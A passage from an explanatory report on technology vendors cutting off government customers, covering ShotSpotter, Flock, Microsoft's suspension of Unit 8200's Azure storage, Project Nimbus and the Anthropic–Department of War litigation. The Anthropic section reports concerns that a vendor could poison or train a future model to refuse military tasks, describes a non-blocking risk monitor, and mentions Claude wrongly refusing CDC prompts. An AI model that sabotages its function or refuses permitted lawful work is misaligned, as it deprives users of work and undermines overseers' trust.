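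A vendor with several products can also keep a customer after losing one contract. While Chicago was winding down ShotSpotter, the city's police began a six-month test of CrimeTracer, a search engine for police records made by the same vendor, SoundThinking. The mayor's spokesman said the city had made no commitment to keep it. Trials like this let officers get used to a product before anyone has to justify buying it, so some will miss it if it is dropped.

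SoundThinking owns its sensors and sells cities access to the alerts, so the sensors can stay up after a city stops paying. San Diego's contract expired in September 2021. According to emails reported by South Side Weekly with WIRED, the company gave a local officer the precise location of a shooting and the number of rounds the next month, and in December 2022 a manager described several hundred sensors there as "active even if the market isn't". San Diego police said the equipment had been inoperable since the contract ended, which is hard to reconcile with the information the company supplied in October. A cancellation is easy to reverse when the microphones still work and city and company staff still talk to each other.

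### PredPol changes its name and then its owner

PredPol used past crime reports to predict crime in small areas. Critics argued that it sent officers back to the neighbourhoods they already policed most. Los Angeles, its best-known customer, dropped it in April 2020, and the police chief cited the budget. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing two months later.

In 2021 PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and described its business as helping police manage patrols. WIRED reported in September 2023 that SoundThinking was taking on Geolitica's engineers, patents and customers, and that Geolitica would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking already sold its own patrol-planning product, ResourceRouter, and could move those customers to it. The following month, with Geolitica already due to close, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield,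 New Jersey, and found that fewer than one in 200 matched a reported crime.

Dozens of cancellations and years of bad press finished PredPol as a company, but another firm took on its technology and staff. A city that had only ended its PredPol contract could later buy a product derived from PredPol's from a firm without its reputation, perhaps without realising it. Santa Cruz's ban would still apply, because it covers the practice rather than a particular product. A company that changes its name isn't always trying to escape a bad reputation. ShotSpotter became SoundThinking the week after Johnson won, but a company would normally plan such a change for months, and by then it had bought several other products that the old name did not describe.

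### Flock Safety and the cameras that came back

Police make a more direct case for Flock's number plate cameras than for predictive software. A camera can alert an officer within seconds that a stolen car or a kidnapper's van has just passed, and the officer can check the plate before acting. The cameras are also more useful when neighbouring towns have them, because suspects drive across boundaries. A city that leaves the network therefore deprives both its own police and its neighbours' police of information. Flock has claimed that its technology helps solve 10 percent of reported crime in the US. The figure comes from the company's own study, and an academic who helped oversee the study later told 404 Media he had concerns about it.

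Many cities cancelled their contracts with Flock, which makes licence plate cameras, because of data sharing with federal agents. In August 2025 Illinois officials said that Flock had broken state law by letting federal border agents search the state's data. Flock paused its federal pilot programmes and added controls on searches, hoping to fix the system and keep its customers, but Evanston gave notice the next day that it was ending its contract.

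Flock took down most of Evanston's cameras in early September and then put them back up without the city's permission, the Evanston RoundTable reported. The contract's notice period had a few days left, but the city had already ordered the cameras off. Because Flock owned the hardware, Evanston needed the company's cooperation to remove it, and could only send a cease-and-desist letter and cover the cameras with plastic and tape until Flock took them down.

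Most of the Flock cancellations in 2025 and 2026 went more smoothly than Chicago's cancellation of ShotSpotter because the people in charge agreed with each other. In Mountain View, an audit of outside access to the city's data gave the police their own reason to object, and the council agreed with them. Chicago's police superintendent had no such reason, since the main complaint about ShotSpotter was how his own officers used it.

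Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of Flock's contract in May 2025, but Mayor Mike Johnston wanted to keep the cameras. In October he announced a five-month extension without asking the council. He didn't need its approval because Flock had agreed to provide the service for free, which put the contract below the amount that requires a council vote.

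## When a vendor cuts off a customer

Flock gave Denver five free months to keep the city as a customer. But a vendor can also cut off a customer that wants to stay, usually for breaking the vendor's *usage policy*, the contract terms that list what customers may not do with a product. A vendor can quickly switch off a product that runs on its own servers, but finding out what the customer is doing and deciding how much to switch off are much harder.

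### Finding a breach and choosing what to suspend

A vendor can learn of a breach from automated checks on its traffic, like those AWS runs on Bedrock, or from an employee, a journalist or a regulator. Automated checks work best when a single request reveals the misuse, such as a request to write malware. They work much less well when the requests are ordinary and the harm comes from their purpose. For example, a request to translate a phone call can look the same whether the speaker has called a helpline or is a civilian being recorded by an army.

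The vendor reviews the evidence of a suspected breach, but its privacy promises limit which records it may open. Business terms often let a vendor suspend service immediately for a serious breach but require notice and time to fix the problem for a lesser one. Notice is fairer to a customer that has an innocent explanation, but it also gives a guilty customer time to copy its data and leave.

The vendor can suspend one feature, one account or the whole relationship. A narrow suspension disrupts less legitimate work, but the customer may get round it by moving the banned work to another account. In a supply chain, even a narrow suspension can harm a client that did nothing wrong. If the vendor cancels the integrator's key because another client misused the model, the invented city also loses its risk score.

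### Microsoft's first review of its work for Israel

Microsoft's dispute over Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, is one of the best-documented cases of a vendor cutting off part of a government. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit would store there, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*.

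In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft investigated with help from an outside firm, interviewing dozens of employees and reading internal documents. In May it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

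Microsoft (2025) conceded that it could not see how customers used software on their own machines. It also could not see into Israel's government cloud, which other companies supply. These limits don't explain what the review missed, because the recordings at the centre of the later scandal were on Microsoft's own servers.

### The Guardian's report and the second review

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, which officers could replay and analyse. According to leaked documents, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to the unit. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) reports that sources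 in the unit said it had used the recordings to research and identify bombing targets in Gaza.

Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The firm's lawyers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, e-mails and messages, and never opened the defence ministry's files. These records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the newspaper and wrote that some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

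That explanation is only partly convincing. The evidence Microsoft acted on in September came from its own records, many of which presumably existed in May. By August, the reviewers knew which unit, service and country to look at. IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group in Seattle, published a shareholder proposal with a similar complaint, that a newspaper found misuse that Microsoft's human rights checks had missed.

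Senior Microsoft staff worried that employees of the company's Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters about what Unit 8200 was doing, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). Several employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists in it.

Vendors have a good reason not to open customers' files. A hospital would be foolish to keep patient records with a company that reads them whenever a newspaper makes an allegation. But a vendor that keeps its promise not to do so will often depend on leaks to enforce its usage policy, so customers whose staff don't talk to journalists are much less likely to face a review.

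### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft told Israeli officials about the breach in the week before its public announcement, according to a Guardian report cited in The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. On 25 September 2025 Smith announced, without naming the unit, that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, the accounts through which Azure customers buy and manage services. The ministry lost access to specific cloud storage and AI services.

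Microsoft still supplied the ministry with software, professional services, other Azure services and language translation, and helped to defend Israel against cyberattacks. The military also controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* reported that Microsoft wouldn't tell the Associated Press how it would stop the surveillance work from moving to one of them. Hossam Nasr, a fired Microsoft employee and an organiser of the staff campaign against the contracts, called the decision a significant win but pointed out that most of the business was intact.

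The unit also had time to prepare. According to techyes, it began moving data off Azure within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Israeli officials told reporters that the unit had backed up its data and that the army had lost no operational capability.

Those officials had reason to play down the loss, and a court case in the United States has since raised doubts about their account. Prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, of taking part in the 7 October attack. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, gave the FBI six recordings of his calls from that day. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* described a document in which a Shin Bet representative told the FBI that Israel had been unable to access the original recordings since September 2025, because Microsoft had blocked the service that held them. Al-Muhtadi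 asked the court to halt the authentication of the six copies.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a copy may be good enough for an intelligence analyst even if a defence lawyer could still ask whether somebody has altered it. If the document is right, Microsoft's decision still let the army use at least some of the data but made evidence harder to test in a criminal trial. A vendor could avoid this problem by freezing the original files and releasing individual recordings when a court needs them.

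### What changed by late 2026

Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that Covington's findings had not changed since September and that the company had given the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate. The document doesn't give the ministry's answer, if there was one. It mentions the reported plan to move the data to a competitor but does not confirm that the move took place.

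Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, and periodic reviews as a customer's work or political circumstances change. It also said it would review how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. This may matter most, because an employee with a foreign clearance may not be free to tell headquarters what a customer is doing. The head of Microsoft's Israeli business was leaving by then, and several other managers had reportedly left, but the summary of the inquiry doesn't mention these departures.

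The day after the September announcement, Human Rights Watch and five other organisations sent Microsoft a letter urging it to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. Microsoft's summary describes better procedures for future contracts but announces no further suspensions.

### The 2020 halt on facial recognition for police

In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft refused a whole class of customers, rather than a single customer with an unusually large amount of data like Unit 8200. The three companies announced limits on facial recognition within four days of each other, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and protests spread across the US.

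| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offering general-purpose facial recognition to anyone | Indefinitely | Systems built for a particular customer |
| Amazon | Police use of face matching in its Rekognition service | One year, extended in 2021 until further notice | Searches for missing people and trafficking victims |
| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | Until a national law regulates the technology | Police in other countries; no clear promise about federal agencies |

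The exceptions in IBM's 2020 pledge became important in 2023, when The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that the company had won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the UK's Home Office, with face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that this was not general-purpose facial recognition and that it still opposed mass surveillance. Its answer is consistent with the wording of the pledge, though many people who welcomed the pledge probably understood it more broadly.

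In January 2024, FedScoop found Amazon's Rekognition in the US Justice Department's list of AI projects at the FBI. Amazon denied relaxing its moratorium and noted that Rekognition has many features that don't involve faces. Outsiders couldn't check whether the moratorium was working without knowing which features the FBI used.

The halts did little to reduce police use directly, because these three companies were not the main suppliers. Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to US police departments. Amazon did have police customers, and the best known, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, stopped using Rekognition. But departments could still buy from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs it has collected from the internet. In 2023 Clearview's chief executive told the BBC that the company had run nearly a million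 searches for US police.

That figure comes from the company, and nobody has a reliable count of all police searches before and after June 2020, so it doesn't prove that departments switched suppliers. It does show that police demand could grow without the three companies. The halts probably had more effect on politics, since city councils could less easily dismiss worries about the technology once three of the largest technology firms had declined to sell it to police.

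Unit 8200 had fewer alternative vendors. Berger (2025) recounts in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that the unit turned to Microsoft after concluding that it lacked the infrastructure to store an entire population's phone calls. Few companies can store thousands of terabytes at short notice. One company's refusal mostly moves the business to another, though a refusal by all of them could have stopped the programme or made it much smaller.

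### A contract that reportedly forbids the vendor to stop

Amazon and Google may have promised not to cut off the Israeli government's cloud services. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply these services to the government, including the military, from data centres inside Israel. A lawyer for the finance ministry said at the time that the terms would prevent the companies from shutting down services in response to a boycott or denying them to particular government bodies.

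In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on leaked finance ministry documents. According to their report, the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks the companies' standard terms. Israel may not resell the technology, infringe copyright or break Israeli law, but can otherwise use the services as it likes. A company that cut Israel off could face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract. The report also found that Microsoft had bid for the contract and lost, partly because it refused some of Israel's demands.

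If the report is accurate, the companies could still cut off the service but gave up much of their legal authority to do so. Google's engineers could disable an account, but the company would then have to pay for doing so. The Pentagon sought similar freedom from Anthropic's usage limits in 2026.

The leaked documents also describe a secret signal. If a foreign court ordered a company to hand over Israeli data and to keep the order confidential, the company would pay the Israeli government a sum based on the telephone code of the court's country. For an order from Italy, whose code is 39, it would pay 3,900 shekels. If the company couldn't reveal even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels.

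Google said it was false to suggest that it had been involved in anything illegal, and Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality duties under binding orders. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law was baseless. These replies mostly concern the secret signal. Google had said earlier that its usage policy applied to Nimbus, but that doesn't settle whether Google could enforce the policy, because a contract can remove the usual penalty for a forbidden use.

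Nimbus therefore gives a buyer almost the opposite of what critics of Microsoft wanted. A government has a reasonable interest in terms like these, since it can't run a tax office or a hospital on software that the supplier may withdraw after a protest at its headquarters. But the terms go too far when they protect every use equally, because a contract could guarantee service for payroll and medical records without guaranteeing it for mass surveillance.

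### Sanctions and the prosecutor's e-mail

A vendor's home government can also push it to cut someone off. The International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences, issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Such sanctions forbid American companies to provide services to the person named, and violators can face heavy fines or prison.

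In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to it.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The court was Microsoft's customer and was not itself under sanctions. Khan was one user of the court's account, so he could lose his mailbox while everyone else's still worked. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators disconnected him, and how much choice the court had. If its administrators did it because they feared losing service for everyone, Microsoft's statement is accurate but leaves out the pressure on the court.

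Microsoft's later conduct suggests that sanctions law gave vendors more discretion over cutting off customers than Khan's case implied. When the US sanctioned four of the court's judges in June 2025, Microsoft did not suspend their e-mail, and it told the New York Times that it had changed its policies for such situations. In April, it had also promised European governments to challenge in court any order to suspend their cloud services. That promise is useful but limited, because Microsoft would have to comply if it lost.

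In October 2025 Handelsblatt, a German business newspaper, reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. The court can run openDesk on machines in Europe, so an American company could no longer close its mailboxes. But the court will have to manage more of the maintenance and security itself, or find European contractors to do it.

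### Should vendors have this power?

Smith defended the Unit 8200 decision by telling staff that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and that like any company it decides what to sell and to whom. On this view, Microsoft was declining to take part in something it had always prohibited, rather than policing Israel. Human Rights Watch goes further and treats refusal as a duty. It cites the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, which Microsoft endorses and which ask companies not to contribute to abuses.

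Berger argues that vendors may also be the only check that works. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and an intelligence agency that has just failed to foresee a major attack has a strong incentive to collect more data. A company that owns the servers can stop a programme even when judges will not intervene.

The opposing argument is that Microsoft is unelected and made its decision without a public hearing or independent appeal. Microsoft's reasoning could also apply much more widely. Berger asks whether a firm that objects to surveillance on its cloud should also worry about a government's use of Word, Excel or Windows. Governments rely on a few suppliers for much of their work, so a cutoff could have serious effects. *How the Microsoft outage impacted courts and governments* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a failure of Microsoft's services in November 2026 affected courts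 and governments around the world. Deliberately suspending a whole government's account could disrupt that government for much longer.

This objection is strongest when the people a system affects can vote on it. A vendor that switched off a popular city service because its executives disliked the mayor would be overriding the city's residents. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israeli elections, so Microsoft could not infer their consent from the Israeli government's approval of the programme. Israelis also have a stake in the programme, including an interest in prosecuting people accused of the 7 October attack, but that is a reason to preserve evidence rather than to keep recording everyone's calls.

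Berger suggests that US lawmakers consider giving the federal government a say in these decisions. That would involve elected officials, but they would not answer to the foreign customer or to the people it watches. Khan's case shows the risk, since the elected government involved was the one that wanted him cut off.

A more promising approach is to limit how vendors use the power. A vendor has a good case for stopping a specific use that its terms already prohibited, once it has told the customer why and heard the reply. It has a much weaker case for shutting down unrelated services to put pressure on a government. By this standard, Microsoft's 2025 decision was mostly sound, and its narrow scope was a strength, though critics disliked it. But Microsoft never explained publicly how it would notice if the same surveillance resumed under another of the ministry's subscriptions.

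## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its terms, and its customer, the US Department of War, responded by trying to stop other organisations from buying from Anthropic too. The Trump administration introduced that name for the Department of Defense in September 2025. Anthropic did not cut off any customer in 2026, unlike Microsoft, which cut off part of a government that wanted to keep using its cloud.

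Two federal courts have ruled on the department's actions, and they disagree. Much of what is known about the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

### Two limits in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

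Anthropic's terms for the Department of War were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the department to use Anthropic's models to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, for example. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human deciding to.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its limits and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He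 repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, the department would have had to make an exception to his policy to let Anthropic keep its limits.

### The deadline and the order to stop

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors that would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

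Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Lin later saw these threats as contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. But a customer can reasonably believe both, since an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to a customer that can't do without it.

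Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But he gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was not helpful during that time.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would have to keep serving the department for up to six months.

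Civilian agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on the AI platform it runs for other agencies, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Department of War's chief information officer gave staff longer, ordering them in early March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

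On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice of two designations, dated the day before. One relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the military's purchases for sensitive national security systems, and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on procurement across the federal government. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. Lin's court in California heard the case about section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the one about section 4713.

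The negotiations had not quite ended by the morning of 4 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been bargaining with Amodei, emailed him about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic could do to a running model

Two days before that email, Michael had written the four-page risk assessment behind the designations. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". A vendor's ability to do that depends on how the model is hosted. Anthropic responded with sworn statements about how the department's systems worked.

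According to these statements, Anthropic's role ended once it had handed a model to the department or a main contractor. Cloud companies and the department then tested the model with prompts that imitated real tasks before anyone could use it in operations. A deployed model could not change on its own, and Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have had to train a new model, which the department would have had to test, approve and install.

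Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude either. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave prompts a risk score but could not block anything or send the scores to Anthropic. The two limits therefore existed only in the contract. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would probably have needed a leak to find out, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

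The government's argument changed as this evidence came in. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic might poison a future model.

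The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. The evidence came from Anthropic's own executives and was not tested at trial. But the department controlled the systems and had a strong reason to contradict the executives if they were wrong, so its failure to do so is fairly convincing evidence that they were right.

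### The government's case

The department's concern about future models is much better founded than its concern about a remote shutdown. An army can't keep using the same model for years while newer ones overtake it, and Anthropic decides how to train each new version. It could train a model to do certain tasks badly or to refuse them, which would make the model as useless in an operation as one that had been switched off. Testers might miss this because they can try only some of the situations in which the model will be used.

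A milder version of this had already happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence. The incident didn't involve Claude Gov, but it shows that a vendor's safety training can unintentionally interfere with lawful government work.

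Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the limits themselves. Even so, if Michael's account is accurate, this was a bad proposal, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone, even if the company is trying to be flexible.

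The department also complained about an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Media reports in the court record named the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

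Michael's worry was reasonable, because a supplier's question during a military campaign could sound like a warning. But before the department took action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to the use in question. Nobody has identified any step Anthropic took to stop that use.

The department's dependence on a single supplier was behind all these complaints. It needed months to remove a product that contractors had also built into their own software. Such a customer has good reason to want a second vendor and terms that the first can't tighten later. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. However, Thayer argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor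 of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

However, most of these arguments apply to every AI vendor. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Its case against Anthropic in particular rested on trust. A vendor that strongly objects to a use has more reason than others to train its models against it, which is a fair argument for buying from someone else. It is harder to see why the same doubt would require a university or a bank with a defence contract to stop using Claude in unrelated work.

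### The district court sets one designation aside

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. On 27 August, she ruled without a trial for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it. Lin read this as covering covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, but Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. She wrote that a vendor doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on particular terms.

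She also found that the department had not followed the law's procedures. The secretary must decide that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth told Congress that none were available but discussed no examples. Under the department's rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

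On the constitutional claims, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it notice and a chance to respond. She pointed to Hegseth's post about "arrogance" and to Michael's complaint that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms in private. Lin rejected this, partly because the department had accepted stricter limits for two years without raising security concerns.

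Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for the ban on "any commercial activity", because the government's lawyers conceded that no law authorised it. The finding would be less convincing if the department had only stopped using Claude, since Hegseth had required "any lawful use" terms from all vendors seven weeks earlier. Her ruling allows for this by letting the department end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

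Lin ruled against Anthropic on its claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and on some of its claims about agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit upholds the other

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case was pending, in an order reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict. In its *Order* (2026), the D.C. Circuit also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before delivery as well as after.

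At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. Section 4713 defines the threat broadly, as coming from "any person" who could "manipulate" how a product is designed or runs and so "deny" the customer its function. The majority held that this definition requires no bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

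The majority also answered the evidence about access, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this reasoning, a vendor that cannot access a running model can still be a supply-chain risk, because the customer will eventually need a new version.

| Issue | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
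|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Covert sabotage or subversion | Any manipulation that could deny the product's function, whatever the motive |
| No access to deployed models | Removed the main reason for the designation | Did not settle the matter, because Anthropic trains each new version |
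| Less intrusive measures | The department showed no sign of having considered any | The secretary could choose "a clean break" over a slow review of every contractor's use |
| No advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful because of the need for speed; any breach of the statute did no harm |
| Punishment for speech | Yes | No; the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

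The courts disagreed about what counts as a risk because they applied laws that define it differently. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

They don't explain why the courts disagreed about motive and urgency. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and the ban on commercial activity, which gave her more evidence of hostility. But Anthropic (2026) had listed a social media post of 27 February among the decisions it asked the D.C. Circuit to review, and both courts relied on Michael's memo. The two courts therefore seem to have drawn opposite conclusions on the constitutional questions from much the same facts.

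Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

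In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, Henderson argues that Anthropic did not fall within the definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly reports that she argued it did.

The majority is right that a failed model does the same damage whatever its developer's motive, but its reading puts few limits on the secretary. Every company that trains a model influences what it will refuse to do, so almost any AI vendor could meet the definition, and the secretary would largely choose which ones to exclude. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, criticises the uncertainty this creates for contractors.

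Henderson's reading would be somewhat less convenient for the department. The department could still stop using Claude itself, but it would have to use ordinary procurement rules to get Claude out of its contractors' products, possibly one contract at a time.

### Four powers that the dispute ran together

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". This charge groups together several powers, which Anthropic and the department held to very different degrees.

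Nobody disputed that the department could stop buying Claude. Amodei had offered to help it stop, and Lin's temporary order in March expressly allowed the department to move to other vendors. If the department had done no more than end its agreement, Anthropic might have had little to sue over.

Anthropic used a vendor's right to refuse terms when it kept its two limits. The government threatened to override that right under the Defense Production Act but never did. Trump and Hegseth's demand for up to six more months of service was also a form of compulsion. Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the department was requiring it to keep supplying Claude while banning contractors from using the model. After the September ruling, a vendor can still refuse terms, but the department may then exclude that vendor from other companies' defence work as well as the department's own.

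According to the court record, Anthropic could not disable a model that the department was already running. Microsoft could switch off Unit 8200's storage because the data sat on Microsoft's servers, but Anthropic had no such control over the department's copies of Claude. It could influence the department by deciding how to train the next version and whether to supply it. That is real power over a customer that needs frequent upgrades, but it takes months to have an effect and can't interrupt an operation.

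Only the government could make others stop buying from Anthropic, and it claimed more of this power than the law gave it. In the invented city, Hegseth's ban would be like the benefits agency dropping the risk score and then forbidding the integrator to buy anything from the vendor, even for clients in other countries. The section 4713 designation is narrower. It keeps contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported, but does not restrict their other work.

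This last power could do the most damage to a vendor. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. The government offered no evidence against this estimate.

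Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior process. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Appeals and the phase-out

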